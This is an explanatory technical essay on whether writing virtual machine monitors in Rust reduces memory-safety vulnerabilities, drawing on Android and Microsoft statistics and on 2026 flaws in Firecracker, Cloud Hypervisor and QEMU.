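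Chromium's description of crosvm's internals gives an example of a check that developers must still make. When a guest reads from a device's address range, crosvm finds the device from the first address alone. If a device has 64 one-byte positions, numbered 0 to 63, and a guest reads four bytes starting at 62, the last two are beyond the end, and the device's code has to allow for this. crosvm also puts each device behind a mutex, so two virtual processors can't change its data at the same time.

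Microsoft published OpenVMM, a Rust monitor, in 2024. It can run on several hypervisors, including KVM and Microsoft's Hyper-V, but its main use is in OpenHCL, where it runs inside the virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the guest's operating system. An attacker who takes it over controls devices and data belonging to that virtual machine but still has to get past Hyper-V to reach the host. A memory error in OpenHCL is therefore not directly comparable to one in Firecracker, which runs on the host.

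### Why a monitor needs unsafe Rust

*Asterinas* (2025), a paper on an operating system written in Rust, explains that the compiler can't verify the low-level control a kernel needs, so Rust allows it only in unsafe blocks. Monitors run as ordinary processes but have much the same problem, for four reasons.

The monitor obtains the guest's memory through the system call `mmap`, which returns an address. Rust's compiler can't determine the size of this memory or when another part of the program will unmap it, so the programmer has to ensure that the code stays within its bounds and doesn't use it after it is unmapped.

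KVM calls are riskier still, because the monitor uses them to set which part of the monitor's memory is presented to the guest. If the monitor passes too large a length, the guest's RAM may include some of the monitor's own data, which the guest can then overwrite with ordinary instructions. Rust's bounds checks cannot stop this write because the monitor's code does not perform it. The monitor can also leave a mapping in place for too long, a fault that Firecracker 1.16.0 fixed in its memory hotplug. Before the fix, Firecracker sometimes removed a block of memory from a guest without making the matching update to KVM, so the guest could retain access to memory that Firecracker treated as free.

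Guest memory can also change while the monitor reads it, but the compiler assumes that memory behind an ordinary shared reference stays the same. Even if the programmer wrote a single read of a length, the compiler may read it twice, once for the check and once for the copy, and a guest could change the value in between. The programmer therefore has to use raw pointers and special read operations that the compiler may not repeat or merge.

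Buffers that the monitor hands to the kernel cause a similar difficulty. The compiler caught the mistake in the earlier device-reset example because the unfinished request was part of the Rust program, but it can't track the use of a buffer by the kernel, which is outside that program. With io_uring, the monitor puts the buffer's address in a queue and continues with other work. If it frees the buffer before the kernel has finished, the kernel may write to memory that now holds something else. The monitor's code has to keep the buffer alive until the kernel reports completion.

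### rust-vmm and the wrapper around guest memory

The usual way to manage these dangers, according to *Asterinas*, is to use unsafe code sparingly and enclose it in safe interfaces. The rust-vmm project does this for monitors. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) describes it as a community effort that Amazon started, with Intel, Red Hat and Google taking part. The project maintains libraries for the parts every monitor needs, such as KVM calls, guest memory and virtio queues, and developers choose the ones they want. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor both use these libraries.

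Its library for guest memory is called vm-memory. It represents a guest address as a separate type, `GuestAddress`, so a programmer can't accidentally use one as an address in the monitor's own memory. Suppose a guest has 128 mebibytes of memory in one region starting at address 0, which makes 134,217,728 bytes. The guest submits a buffer of 4,096 bytes at address 134,217,000, and the monitor wants to fill it:

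```rust
let start = GuestAddress(134_217_000);
let buffer = memory.get_slice(start, 4096)?;
buffer.write_slice(&data, 0)?;
```

The second line requests access to the buffer through the library. The library finds the region containing the starting address and calculates that only 728 bytes remain in it, so it returns an error. The question mark passes the error to the calling function before anything is written. If the length had been 512, the library would have added the guest's offset to the region's host address and returned a `VolatileSlice`, which contains a raw pointer and a length.

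A `VolatileSlice` lets the monitor copy data in and out of guest memory but doesn't provide an ordinary Rust reference to it, so the compiler can't assume that the guest's bytes will stay the same. The library also lets a monitor read a type directly from guest memory only if the programmer has promised, in unsafe code, that every combination of bits is valid for that type. This rules out `bool`, which must be 0 or 1 in Rust, because a guest could put a 2 there.

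This design puts most of the dangerous pointer arithmetic in one place, where reviewers can concentrate on it. Outside experts have also audited rust-vmm. But a monitor can still check a length and then read it again after the guest has changed it, and the library can't check whether a request uses the right part of guest memory.

Because these monitors share code, they are not independent tests of Rust. A flaw in vm-memory could expose several of them at once, and a fix can help them all. Cloud Hypervisor also took a good deal of its code from Firecracker and crosvm. A clean record in all three would therefore be weaker evidence for Rust than clean records in three monitors with separate code.

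### Separating the language from the small design

If Firecracker turns out to have far fewer escape flaws than QEMU, Rust is only one possible reason.

| Difference | QEMU | Firecracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Mostly C | Rust |
| Code size in 2020 | Over a million lines, including KVM | About 50,000 lines |
| First release | 2003 | 2018 |
| Devices | A large collection, including USB, video and audio | Four at first, at least ten by 2026 |
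| Confinement | Largely up to the operator | A filter by default and a jailer to go with it |

Confinement changes how many of a monitor's flaws lead to control of the host, but it doesn't reduce the number of flaws. QEMU's age can affect a comparison in either direction, because researchers have had longer to find its flaws, which increases its count, and its developers have had longer to fix them.

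A rough calculation suggests that a monitor's size could matter more than its language. Suppose a large monitor in C has 100 flaws, spread evenly through its code, and 65 of them are memory errors. *Asterinas* cites an estimate of 60–70% for the share of memory errors among vulnerabilities in C system software. A C monitor with 96% less code would have 4 flaws, while a Rust monitor of the original size would have 35, even if Rust removed every memory error. A small Rust monitor would have one or two, so comparing it only with the large C monitor could make Rust seem responsible for a reduction that came mostly from size.

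These numbers overstate the effect of size, since a guest can't reach most of QEMU's code and the flaws aren't spread evenly. But they show why comparing the raw flaw counts of Firecracker and QEMU is weak evidence about Rust. The proportion of flaws that are memory errors is a better measure, because removing devices from a C monitor should leave it roughly the same, whereas Rust should lower it sharply. Firecracker has so few published flaws, though, that one more can change its proportion a lot.

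A small monitor in C would be a useful comparison. Since version 4.2, QEMU has offered a stripped-down virtual machine that was inspired by Firecracker and starts about as fast. An example in QEMU's *‘microvm’ virtual platform (microvm)* gives the guest only a virtio console, disk and network card. Researchers could compare the flaws a guest can reach in this configuration with those in Firecracker's versions of the same devices. This would remove most of the difference in the number of devices, but QEMU's disk and network code also supports many other configurations, so it is still larger and older. Intel tried a more thorough reduction with NEMU, a version of QEMU for modern cloud workloads, but the project ended too soon to build up much of a record.

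Comparing Rust monitors with each other tests the effect of design, because they share a language. If Cloud Hypervisor has more flaws than Firecracker, and the extra ones are in features Firecracker lacks, that is evidence for keeping the design small. Comparing Firecracker before and after it added PCI support is a similar test within one project. Rust neither requires nor supplies a system-call filter, so confinement also varies among Rust monitors. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no filter on any of the 16 threads of libkrun, a lightweight Rust monitor, so an attacker who took over that process would have many more system calls available than in Firecracker.

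The cleanest experiment would run C and Rust versions of the same device under the same monitor. Vhost-user makes this possible because the device runs in its own process and can be written in a different language from the monitor. Two teams could write a disk device to the same specification, confine both versions in the same way, and give them to the same attackers for the same length of time. A project that moves gradually from C or C++ to Rust is a less controlled comparison, but it has far more code and years of data. Its developers, purpose and methods of finding flaws stay roughly constant, although its Rust code is newer than its C or C++ code.

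## Counts of memory-safety vulnerabilities before and after a change of language

People who argue for memory-safe languages from statistics usually claim that about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in C and C++ software are memory-safety flaws. They also cite projects, most importantly Android, where such flaws became rare after a change of language. The evidence is good for phones and browsers, but neither the 70% figure nor the size of the decline applies directly to a virtual machine monitor.

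### Where the 70% figure comes from

Microsoft and Google's Chromium project both attribute about 70% of vulnerabilities to memory-safety flaws, but they counted different things. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) covers vulnerabilities of any severity to which the company assigned a CVE each year. Microsoft's engineers had presented the figure at a conference in February 2019, and according to Slashdot's *Chrome* (2020) it covered the previous 12 years. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers only bugs of high or critical severity. Of 912 such bugs that had affected the browser's stable release since 2015, about 70% were mistakes with C or C++ pointers, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

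Slides from Microsoft (2020) break down the company's figure of "about 70%" by year and type. In 2019, 454 of 670 vulnerabilities (68%) were memory-safety flaws. From 2006 to 2019, the total was 3,081 of 4,438 (69%), so "about 70%" is a fair average, though the yearly share ranged from 56% in 2011 to 84% in 2014.

In the same counts, the share of memory-safety flaws barely changed, from 70% of the total in 2006 to 68% in 2019, while their number rose from 89 to 454. Training that prevented every kind of flaw equally would also leave the share unchanged, so the steady share doesn't quite support Microsoft's conclusion in another post (2019) that tools and training were not preventing memory-safety flaws.

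The share also depends on which flaws count as memory-safety flaws. Microsoft's 454 include 94 out-of-bounds reads, which can reveal secrets but don't overwrite anything. Without them, the share for 2019 is 54%. Published figures vary even for the same product. Microsoft's slides give about 90% for Android and about 60% for severe Chrome bugs, while Google's own figures are 76% for Android in 2019 and 70% for Chrome. Android's documentation page *Memory safety* gives "over 60%" for high-severity flaws. Differences in period, severity and definition could easily explain this variation.

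In an October post, Google (2024) gave the now familiar estimate that memory-safety bugs cause about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe code. It also estimated that 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits (attacks that begin before a fix exists) are memory-safety flaws. The second figure is more relevant to escapes because it counts flaws that attackers exploited, although attackers choose their targets and Google's data may contain few virtual machines.

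According to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, 2025 guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency puts the memory-safety share of Microsoft's vulnerabilities at 50%, down from 70% in 2016. A current estimate for C and C++ software in general should probably be lower than 70%, and less certain.

### Android from 2019 to 2025

Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. By 2024 the share was 24%, as Google (2024) reported that September. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

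A share can fall simply because people find more flaws of other kinds, so the totals matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019. Google had counted 27 for 2024 by September and projected 36 for the full year. Dividing each count by its share gives a rough total:

| | 2019 | 2024 (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all flaws | 76% | 24% |
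| All flaws, calculated | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other flaws, calculated | about 70 | about 114 |

Memory-safety flaws in Android fell by 84%, and the total roughly halved. Other flaws seem to have increased by more than half, perhaps because Android had more code or because researchers turned to them as memory errors became scarce. If other flaws had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would have been 34% instead of 24%. Most of the fall in the share therefore comes from the drop in memory-safety flaws, and the rest from the growth in other flaws. In 2023, the share fell even though the number of memory-safety flaws rose slightly, which Google attributes to an unusually high number of reports that year.

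It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to Rust. Android 12 introduced Rust as a platform language in 2021, but Vander Stoep's chart of net additions shows very little Rust before 2023, and Rust additions only overtook C++ in 2025. The memory-safety share of vulnerabilities had already dropped below 70% in 2022. Android also uses Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and Google says its parallel work to make the C and C++ code safer may have helped. The record supports crediting the improvement to memory-safe languages combined with hardening of the old code, and Rust's contribution probably grew over time.

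The figures for late 2026 are much larger and harder to interpret. Google fixed 25 Android flaws in October, more than 200 in November and 85 in December, according to Ionut Arghire's reports *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, and The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). The three-month total of over 310 is about twice the calculated total for all of 2024, though the monthly updates may cover components that Google's yearly figures leave out. These totals don't show how many of the flaws were memory errors. If a fifth were, there would be about 62 memory errors, more than in all of 2024 despite the lower share. Android's falling share of memory errors is therefore not enough to show that risk fell in 2026 without the count as well.

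### Why the count fell while most of the code stayed in C and C++

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, so a fall of 84% looks surprising. Google explains that vulnerabilities have something like a half-life. People keep finding and fixing flaws in existing code, so if nobody adds new ones, the number left shrinks exponentially. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the fraction remaining after t years is e^(−t/λ).

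In Android and Chromium, the average lifetime of a vulnerability, λ, is about 2.5 years. Suppose a C program contains 100 memory errors and its developers write all new code in Rust from now on. After five years, about 14 of the errors remain (e^(−5/2.5) ≈ 0.14), so the density of flaws in the old code is 7.4 times lower than when it was new. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured for open-source software in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), the ratio is 3.4.

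Google simulated a project that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities had dropped sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown. The actual number in Android fell even faster.

This is a persuasive account of why a project can get most of the benefit without rewriting everything, but it has a weakness that matters a lot for isolation software. The measured average lifetime of a flaw leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the true average must be longer. The curve also depends on how well people searched during those years. If AI systems search old code much more thoroughly, reported flaws will rise for a while, and an attacker with such a system would find more flaws in old C code than the curve predicts.

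Because of the half-life, the choice of language matters most at the start of a monitor's life, when it has no old code that people have already searched for flaws. Writing a new monitor in C would therefore be a poor decision. Replacing one of QEMU's old devices with a Rust version should remove fewer memory errors than the average for C code suggests, because people have already found many of that device's errors. The replacement is also new code, so it brings new logic flaws.

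### One flaw in five million lines

Vander Stoep also compares the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in each language. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The ratio is 5,000 to 1, which Vander Stoep reports conservatively as "more than 1000x".

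The single Rust flaw is CVE-2025-48530, a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. The Hacker News reports a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Google fixed the flaw before any public release and assigned the CVE so that the patch would get priority. Rust's rules did not stop this overflow, but Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would have. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which a program may not touch, so an overflow that runs off the end of a block causes a crash instead of silent corruption. Device makers are not yet required to use Scudo. A monitor would have this protection only if its developers chose an allocator that provides it.

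Chance is not a serious objection to the comparison, even though the Rust count is only one. The standard 95% interval for a single observed event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 events, or 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines here. Even at the top of that range, Rust's density is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

A better objection is that people have been looking for flaws in the C and C++ code for longer. If flaws in Rust came to light as quickly as those in C++, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, people would have found 55% of the flaws in two-year-old code. Correcting for the rest would less than double the Rust figure. The gap would shrink from 5,000-fold to 10-fold only if people had found just one in every 500 of Android's Rust flaws.

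Expert reviewers have missed flaws in other Rust code. For years they overlooked the memory-safety bugs that Bae reported in Rust's standard library in November 2026. But Bae reported several bugs, not hundreds, in a very widely used library. The exact ratio is not very reliable, but Android's Rust would be as flawed as its C++ only if the count had missed an enormous number of Rust flaws.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as risky as C or C++ code, Google would have expected about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities in them, but it had found one. Vander Stoep suggests three possible reasons: unsafe blocks leave most of Rust's checks on, programmers enclose unsafe code in small interfaces that they can reason about separately, and reviewers look at it more carefully.

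These reasons apply to monitors too, but much of a monitor's unsafe code is unusually exposed because it handles guest memory. A monitor the size of Firecracker in 2020, about 50,000 lines, would have a 1% chance of containing a memory-safety flaw at Android's density for Rust, and would contain 50 at its density for C and C++. Firecracker has had at least one, the out-of-bounds write in its PCI transport. One flaw in 50,000 lines is 20 per million, a hundred times Android's density for Rust and a fiftieth of its density for C and C++. Firecracker has grown since 2020 and one flaw is weak evidence, but Android's density for Rust looks too optimistic for a monitor.

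### Whether 70% applies to QEMU, KVM and Xen

For QEMU there is a direct count. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Isolation*, sorted 134 QEMU CVEs from 2019 to 2024 by cause and by whether the flaw could corrupt memory:

| Cause | CVEs | Of which corrupt memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-bounds write | 30 | 30 |
| Use-after-free | 15 | 13 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 14 | 0 |
| Information leak | 13 | 0 |
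| Integer overflow | 7 | 6 |
| Uninitialised variable | 1 | 1 |
| Logic, crash and other | 54 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 50 |

Only 37% of the flaws corrupt memory, but a fair comparison with the 70% figure has to use the broader definition, which includes reads. Writes, reads, use-after-free and the uninitialised variable account for 60 flaws, or 45%. Adding the six integer overflows that end in corruption gives 49%, and counting every information leak as a memory error would bring it to 59%. The 70% figure is too high for QEMU under any of these definitions.

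This weakens the case for changing only the language. In the previous section's rough calculation, a Rust version of a large C monitor with 100 flaws still had 35 of them. If 49% of the flaws were memory errors, the Rust version would still have 51.

However, a count of CVEs gives crashes and escapes equal weight. Many of QEMU's 54 "logic, crash and other" flaws may only let a guest stop its own virtual machine, while others in the same category may break isolation. Since writes that corrupt memory are more dangerous, Rust could remove well under half of QEMU's vulnerabilities and still remove most of the dangerous ones. A better measure would be the share of escape flaws that are memory errors, but this can't be calculated from the total number of CVEs.

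*Why QEMU should move from C to Rust* (2020), a post by one of the project's maintainers, describes most QEMU security bugs as C programming bugs but gives no percentage. "C programming bugs" is a loose category, which may be why "most" sounds higher than the count by Pan and colleagues. The project had used code checkers, testing and coding rules for years, but new bugs of the same kinds kept appearing. The maintainer did not want to convert QEMU's more than 1.5 million lines of code, and proposed writing new devices in Rust as separate programs.

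Memory-safety vulnerabilities still appear in QEMU. Debian's *Information on source package qemu* lists a buffer overflow in QEMU's virtual sound card and a use-after-free in an emulated disk controller, both with 2024 CVE numbers. Safe Rust would have prevented either from corrupting memory. Leaving out both devices, as Firecracker does, would also have worked in any language.

The evidence for the hypervisors KVM and Xen is thinner. *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data* (Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues, 2019) lists 83 flaws in Xen and 20 in KVM from the US vulnerability database for 2016 and 2017. It classifies them by the function affected, the type of attack and where the attacker starts. These categories don't show how many were memory errors. Unlike a device emulator, a hypervisor manages page tables and processor state, and a mistake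 there can give a guest access to the wrong memory without any faulty pointer in the hypervisor's own code. The share of memory errors could well be lower in hypervisors than in QEMU, and there is no good reason to assume that it is 70%.

### How much removing flaws lowers the chance of a breach

Even if the 70% figure were right, a monitor would not necessarily be 70% safer after a change of language. If it had ten exploitable flaws and the change removed seven, three would remain, and any one of them would be enough for an escape.

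Suppose an attacker has probability p of finding and being able to use any particular flaw, independently of the others. The attacker misses one flaw with probability 1 − p and misses all ten with probability (1 − p)^10, so the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − p)^10. With three flaws left, it is 1 − (1 − p)^3.

| Chance p for each flaw | Breach chance with ten flaws | With three flaws | Reduction in percentage points |
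| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 14% | 26 |
| 0.16 | 83% | 41% | 42 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 66% | 31 |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 99% | under 1 |

Removing 70% of the flaws removes about 70% of the risk from a weak attacker, but a smaller proportion as the attacker improves. The reduction in percentage points grows at first, peaks when p, the chance that the attacker finds any given flaw, is about 0.16, and then shrinks. An attacker who finds four out of five flaws will almost certainly find at least one of the three that remain. The inevitable-flaw argument therefore still holds against a strong enough attacker after the change of language.

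The result depends heavily on how many of the exploitable flaws are memory errors. If the language removed four of the ten, close to the 37% of QEMU's CVEs that corrupt memory, the breach chance at p = 0.3 would fall from 97% to 88%, which is hardly worth a rewrite. If it removed nine, the chance would fall to 30%. Both cases are compatible with the QEMU count, which does not show how many of the other flaws allow an escape.

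The calculation also treats all flaws as equally hard to exploit, although logic flaws are usually less useful to an attacker than memory corruption. If the three remaining flaws each had a chance of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the breach chance would be 27%, not 66%. Vander Stoep adds that attackers combine memory errors to get past other defences, so making these errors rarer also strengthens those defences. If an attacker who controlled the monitor still had only a one-in-five chance of escaping its confinement, the breach chance would fall from 27% to about 5%.

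Vulnerability counts may understate the number of logic flaws. Automated testing tools often feed a program strange inputs and watch for a crash. Memory errors tend to cause crashes, especially when the tester adds memory checks, but a monitor that reads the wrong customer's disk sector keeps running normally. Decades of this kind of testing have probably found a larger share of the memory errors than of the logic flaws. AI models can increasingly read code and work out what it was supposed to do. An attacker with that ability doesn't need a crash to notice a flaw, so the remaining flaws may not stay hard to find.

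## Memory-corruption flaws found in Rust monitors

Rust monitors have few enough published memory-corruption flaws to examine individually. The two best documented are from 2026, one in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor. Before then, the most reassuring evidence was an audit of the libraries both monitors use.

### The 2023 audit of rust-vmm

In September 2023, two experts from the German security company X41 spent 30 person-days reading the source code of 11 rust-vmm libraries. They looked for ways in which a guest could read or corrupt the host's memory, reach another guest or crash the monitor, and they also looked for logic errors. Moesl-Canaval and Femmer (2023), in *Code Review of the Rust VMM Project*, reported no vulnerability with a direct effect on security. They did record six lesser weaknesses:

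| What the auditors noticed | What could follow |
| --- | --- |
| A module called "rand" takes its values from a clock | A programmer may rely on it for values that nobody can predict |
| A function divides by a page size without checking for zero | Panic |
| A function uses an index without checking it | Panic |
| A length turns negative when the code converts it | Out-of-bounds write |
| An error path doesn't release a file name | Memory leak |
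| The library doesn't check a length that the caller's own code returns | The library may skip over a gap in guest memory |

The unchecked index and the negative length are similar mistakes with different results. The index selects an entry in an ordinary Rust list, so the compiler's bounds check stops the program. The length goes to code that clears memory without such a check. In the auditors' test, the length is 2^64 − 256, which the code reads as the signed number −256. The function should report that the length exceeds its limit, but it starts clearing memory and the process crashes. The auditors considered the security impact negligible because users of the library could not call this function directly. The maintainers fixed the flaw within a week.

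This is a good result for code that handles hostile input, but 30 person-days is less than three days per library. The auditors considered that enough for reasonable coverage but warned that no audit can rule out further bugs. They recommended repeating the audit regularly, because a change in one part of the code can affect the security of another. Their review didn't cover the code that Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor add to the libraries, and according to the public records, both 2026 flaws were in the monitors themselves.

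According to NVD, CVE-2023-41051 affected every version of vm-memory, the guest-memory library, from 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.12.2. The library lets developers supply their own implementation of `get_slice`, the function that provides access to a stretch of guest memory. The affected versions didn't check that the returned slice was as long as the one requested. If an implementation returned 4 bytes when the library requested 8, the library could still access all 8, half of them out of bounds.

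vm-memory's own versions of `get_slice` always returned the right length, so a monitor was exposed only if its developers wrote their own version and ignored the documentation. The flaw fits Bae's second pattern, in which a library relies on its user's code being correct. It is also the kind of CVE that without.boats objects to. It would be a mistake to count this flaw as evidence that guests could escape from Rust monitors.

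RustSec's *Improper Synchronization and Race Condition in vm-memory* describes an earlier flaw in the same library that had a more practical effect. Attackers could cut off networking because two functions accessed memory incorrectly. The flaw affected ARM processors, but on ordinary 64-bit PC processors it affected only programs built with one particular C library.

### An out-of-bounds write in Firecracker

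On 7 April 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's PCI transport. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), it affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0. An attacker with administrator rights in the guest might be able to use it to crash the monitor or run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or certain configurations of snapshots (saved copies of a running virtual machine).

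The operator also had to have turned on PCI, which is off by default. Amazon said that none of its own services were affected and advised others to upgrade to 1.14.4 or 1.15.1. They could also go back to the older transport, with some loss of disk and network speed.

A guest must set up a device in a fixed order. Its driver agrees with the device on which features to use, then configures the queues, then activates the device. Firecracker's PCI transport didn't enforce this order, so the guest could change the queue configuration after activation. Anthropic (2026), which lists the flaw among its models' findings and reported it to Amazon, specifies that the guest could still write the queue size. A check made when the device starts can't cover a size that the guest sets afterwards. According to Firecracker's release notes, the corrected transport rejects queue settings that arrive at the wrong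 stage.

The older transport already did this, so new code introduced the mistake. The auditors' advice about changes seems right in hindsight, although it was about rust-vmm.

Amazon's advisory doesn't identify the faulty lines. Safe Rust would have panicked instead of writing out of bounds, so the write almost certainly went through unsafe code. But the missing check could have been in safe code that handled the guest's settings, as with the growable array described earlier, so someone who reviewed only Firecracker's unsafe blocks might have missed the flaw.

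Rust can help enforce rules about the order of operations, but only if programmers design for it. They can give inactive and active devices different types, and define the function that sets the queue size only for the inactive type. The guest could still send a new size while the device was active, but the monitor's code couldn't apply it without first establishing that the device was inactive. The compiler would enforce a rule that programmers otherwise have to remember in every transport.

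MITRE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) gives a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation as of the day after publication. The operator normally supplies Firecracker's guest kernel, and so has partial control over some of the conditions an attacker needs to run code. A service that lets customers bring their own kernel has less protection. An attacker who gained control of the Firecracker process would still be inside the jailer, if the operator had used it.

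### A use-after-free in Cloud Hypervisor

Cloud Hypervisor's flaw, CVE-2026-45782, lasted longer. According to NVD, it affected about 30 major versions, from 21.0 until 51.2. It was in the code that finishes disk requests. A guest could submit two requests with the same number, and if the kernel finished the duplicate before the original, the monitor released a buffer that the kernel was still reading or writing. The kernel could then corrupt memory that no longer belonged to the request.

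The number identifies the request's first descriptor. A normal driver wouldn't reuse it while that request was still in progress, but Cloud Hypervisor didn't prevent a hostile driver from doing so.

The flaw required asynchronous disk access, for example through io_uring. This condition was easier to meet than Firecracker's, because io_uring had long been the default on hosts that supported it. Many installations were probably exposed without anyone enabling an unusual feature.

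The compiler accepts a version of the earlier device-reset example in which the kernel is the one using the buffer:

```rust
let mut buffer = vec![0u8; 4096];        // the monitor owns a buffer
let address = buffer.as_mut_ptr();       // a raw pointer to it
unsafe { queue.submit(address, 4096) };  // the kernel will use it later
drop(buffer);                            // the compiler accepts this
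```

The compiler works out lifetimes by following references through the source code. A raw pointer has no lifetime, so the compiler treats the buffer as no longer borrowed after the second line. The kernel may need the buffer for another millisecond or second, depending on the disk. The source code doesn't determine that time, so even a much more advanced compiler couldn't calculate it.

The monitor therefore has to keep its own record of which buffer belongs to which request. If the guest chooses the numbers that identify requests in that record, and two requests have the same number, the monitor can release the wrong buffer. The kernel then writes to freed memory, whereas the same mistake in purely safe code would only be a logic flaw.

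A better interface could take ownership of the buffer and return it only when the kernel had finished. The compiler would then reject the last line of the example. But the library behind that interface would still have to match each finished request with its buffer, the step that failed here. The monitor could make the match reliable by giving every request a unique number. The protection comes from the library's design and a correct record of which buffer belongs to which request, and a C programmer could keep the same record.

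NVD describes the result as corruption of freed memory and doesn't mention running code on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives a severity of 8.9, slightly higher than Firecracker's 8.7. It rates the attack as less complex and as needing no special privileges. An ordinary program in a guest normally can't write to the disk queue, so the rating probably treats the whole guest as the attacker. That is reasonable for a service that rents out virtual machines, but it makes the flaw look easier to reach for a program without administrator rights in a guest.

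### The flaw in an unnamed monitor

Also on 7 April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described another memory-corruption flaw, which Anthropic's model had found in a memory-safe monitor used in production. The report did not name the monitor. An unsafe operation let a hostile guest make an out-of-bounds write to the host process's memory. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could easily use the flaw for a denial of service and might be able to use it as part of a larger attack. The model could not produce a working exploit.

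They didn't say which language the monitor was written in, and their examples of unsafe operations came from Rust, Java and Python. Rust is by far the most likely, since the best-known memory-safe monitors are written in it.

The model's failure to exploit the flaw is encouraging, but it is one result from one model. The flaw may be very hard to exploit, or the model may have missed a way to do it. The discovery of the flaw is stronger evidence, because it shows a hole in the monitor's isolation from the guest even without a working exploit.

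Anthropic published a hash of the document containing its evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a document that lets others check later that the document hasn't changed. Anthropic promised to replace the hash with the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the developers. If it reported the flaw by the day of the post, the deadline passed by about 20 August. But the post still shows only the hash and doesn't name the monitor.

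The flaw that Carlini and colleagues described may be the Firecracker flaw, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Both are out-of-bounds writes that a guest can cause, Anthropic reported both, and the announcements came out on the same day. As of 2 November 2026, Firecracker is also the only virtual machine monitor among the CVE records on Anthropic's public list of findings. However, Carlini and colleagues described their flaw as unpatched, while Amazon named corrected versions that same day, although one announcement could have been a few hours out of date.

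The list doesn't connect its Firecracker entry with the April post. Comparing the hashes doesn't help, because the post used a 224-bit hash and the list uses a 512-bit one, so the same document would have a different hash in each. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company names a project only when the disclosure period closes, so a flaw in a different monitor could still be among the unnamed entries. Without a source that connects them, the two reports could describe the same flaw or separate ones.

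### A similar mistake in QEMU

QEMU also had a flaw in 2026 that involved the size of a virtio queue. According to QEMU's *virtio* patch notes, the monitor allocated a table for a default number of queue entries but accepted sizes up to 1,024 from the guest. The default is typically 256, according to *CWE-787 / CWE-125* by Hatsune (2026), one of three people QEMU credits with reporting the flaw. If the guest chose a size larger than the default, QEMU could read and write past the end of the table.

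This required in-order queues, an optional feature in which the monitor returns finished requests in the order the guest made them. Before QEMU supported the feature, the missing comparison did little harm because, as Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-50626* (2026) explains, the guest usually allocates the memory for a queue. With in-order queues, QEMU allocates its own memory for each entry, so the old size mismatch became an overflow.

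| | Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 | QEMU, CVE-2026-50626 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Rust | C |
| Missing check | Whether the device is already active | Whether the queue size fits the monitor's table |
| Optional feature | PCI transport | In-order queues |
| Worst stated effect | Possibly running code on the host | Out-of-bounds reads and writes |
| Severity | 8.7 | 8.8, on an older version of the scale |
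| Correction | Reject settings at the wrong stage | Reject the size and mark the device as broken |

In both monitors, developers added an optional feature without fully checking what the guest could do to the queue settings. Rust doesn't prevent that kind of oversight, but it would probably have prevented the overflow in QEMU. If QEMU's table had been an ordinary Rust list, an attempt to go past its end would have caused a panic.

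That protection was not enough in Firecracker. One likely reason is that a monitor can keep its own tables in ordinary Rust lists but has to use unsafe code to access the queues, which are in guest memory. Amazon's advisory isn't detailed enough to confirm this. If it is right, rewriting QEMU's virtio code in Rust would remove flaws like CVE-2026-50626, but flaws like Firecracker's could still occur.

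### What the language changed

These cases don't show how much less often memory errors occur in Rust monitors. QEMU had at least two other out-of-bounds writes in its virtio code in 2026. QEMU's *libvduse* patch notes describe one, in which a library accepted a queue size from the kernel without checking it. Debian's *CVE-2026-48914* describes the other, in which the virtual disk didn't check the size of the guest's buffers before writing data. That makes at least three such flaws in QEMU's virtio code in one year, compared with at least one memory-corruption flaw each in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor.

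The numbers are too close, and the monitors differ too much in size and age, to support much of a conclusion about Rust. The Android figures are much better evidence that Rust reduces the rate of memory-corruption flaws. The monitor cases mainly show that these flaws still occur in Rust code that handles guest memory and kernel requests.

They also leave out the mistakes that Rust's protections caught. Developers don't usually publish a CVE when the compiler rejects a mistake before release, and a bounds check that turns an overflow into a panic may attract little attention. The X41 auditors found an example of the second kind, an unchecked index that could corrupt memory in C but only causes a panic in Rust.

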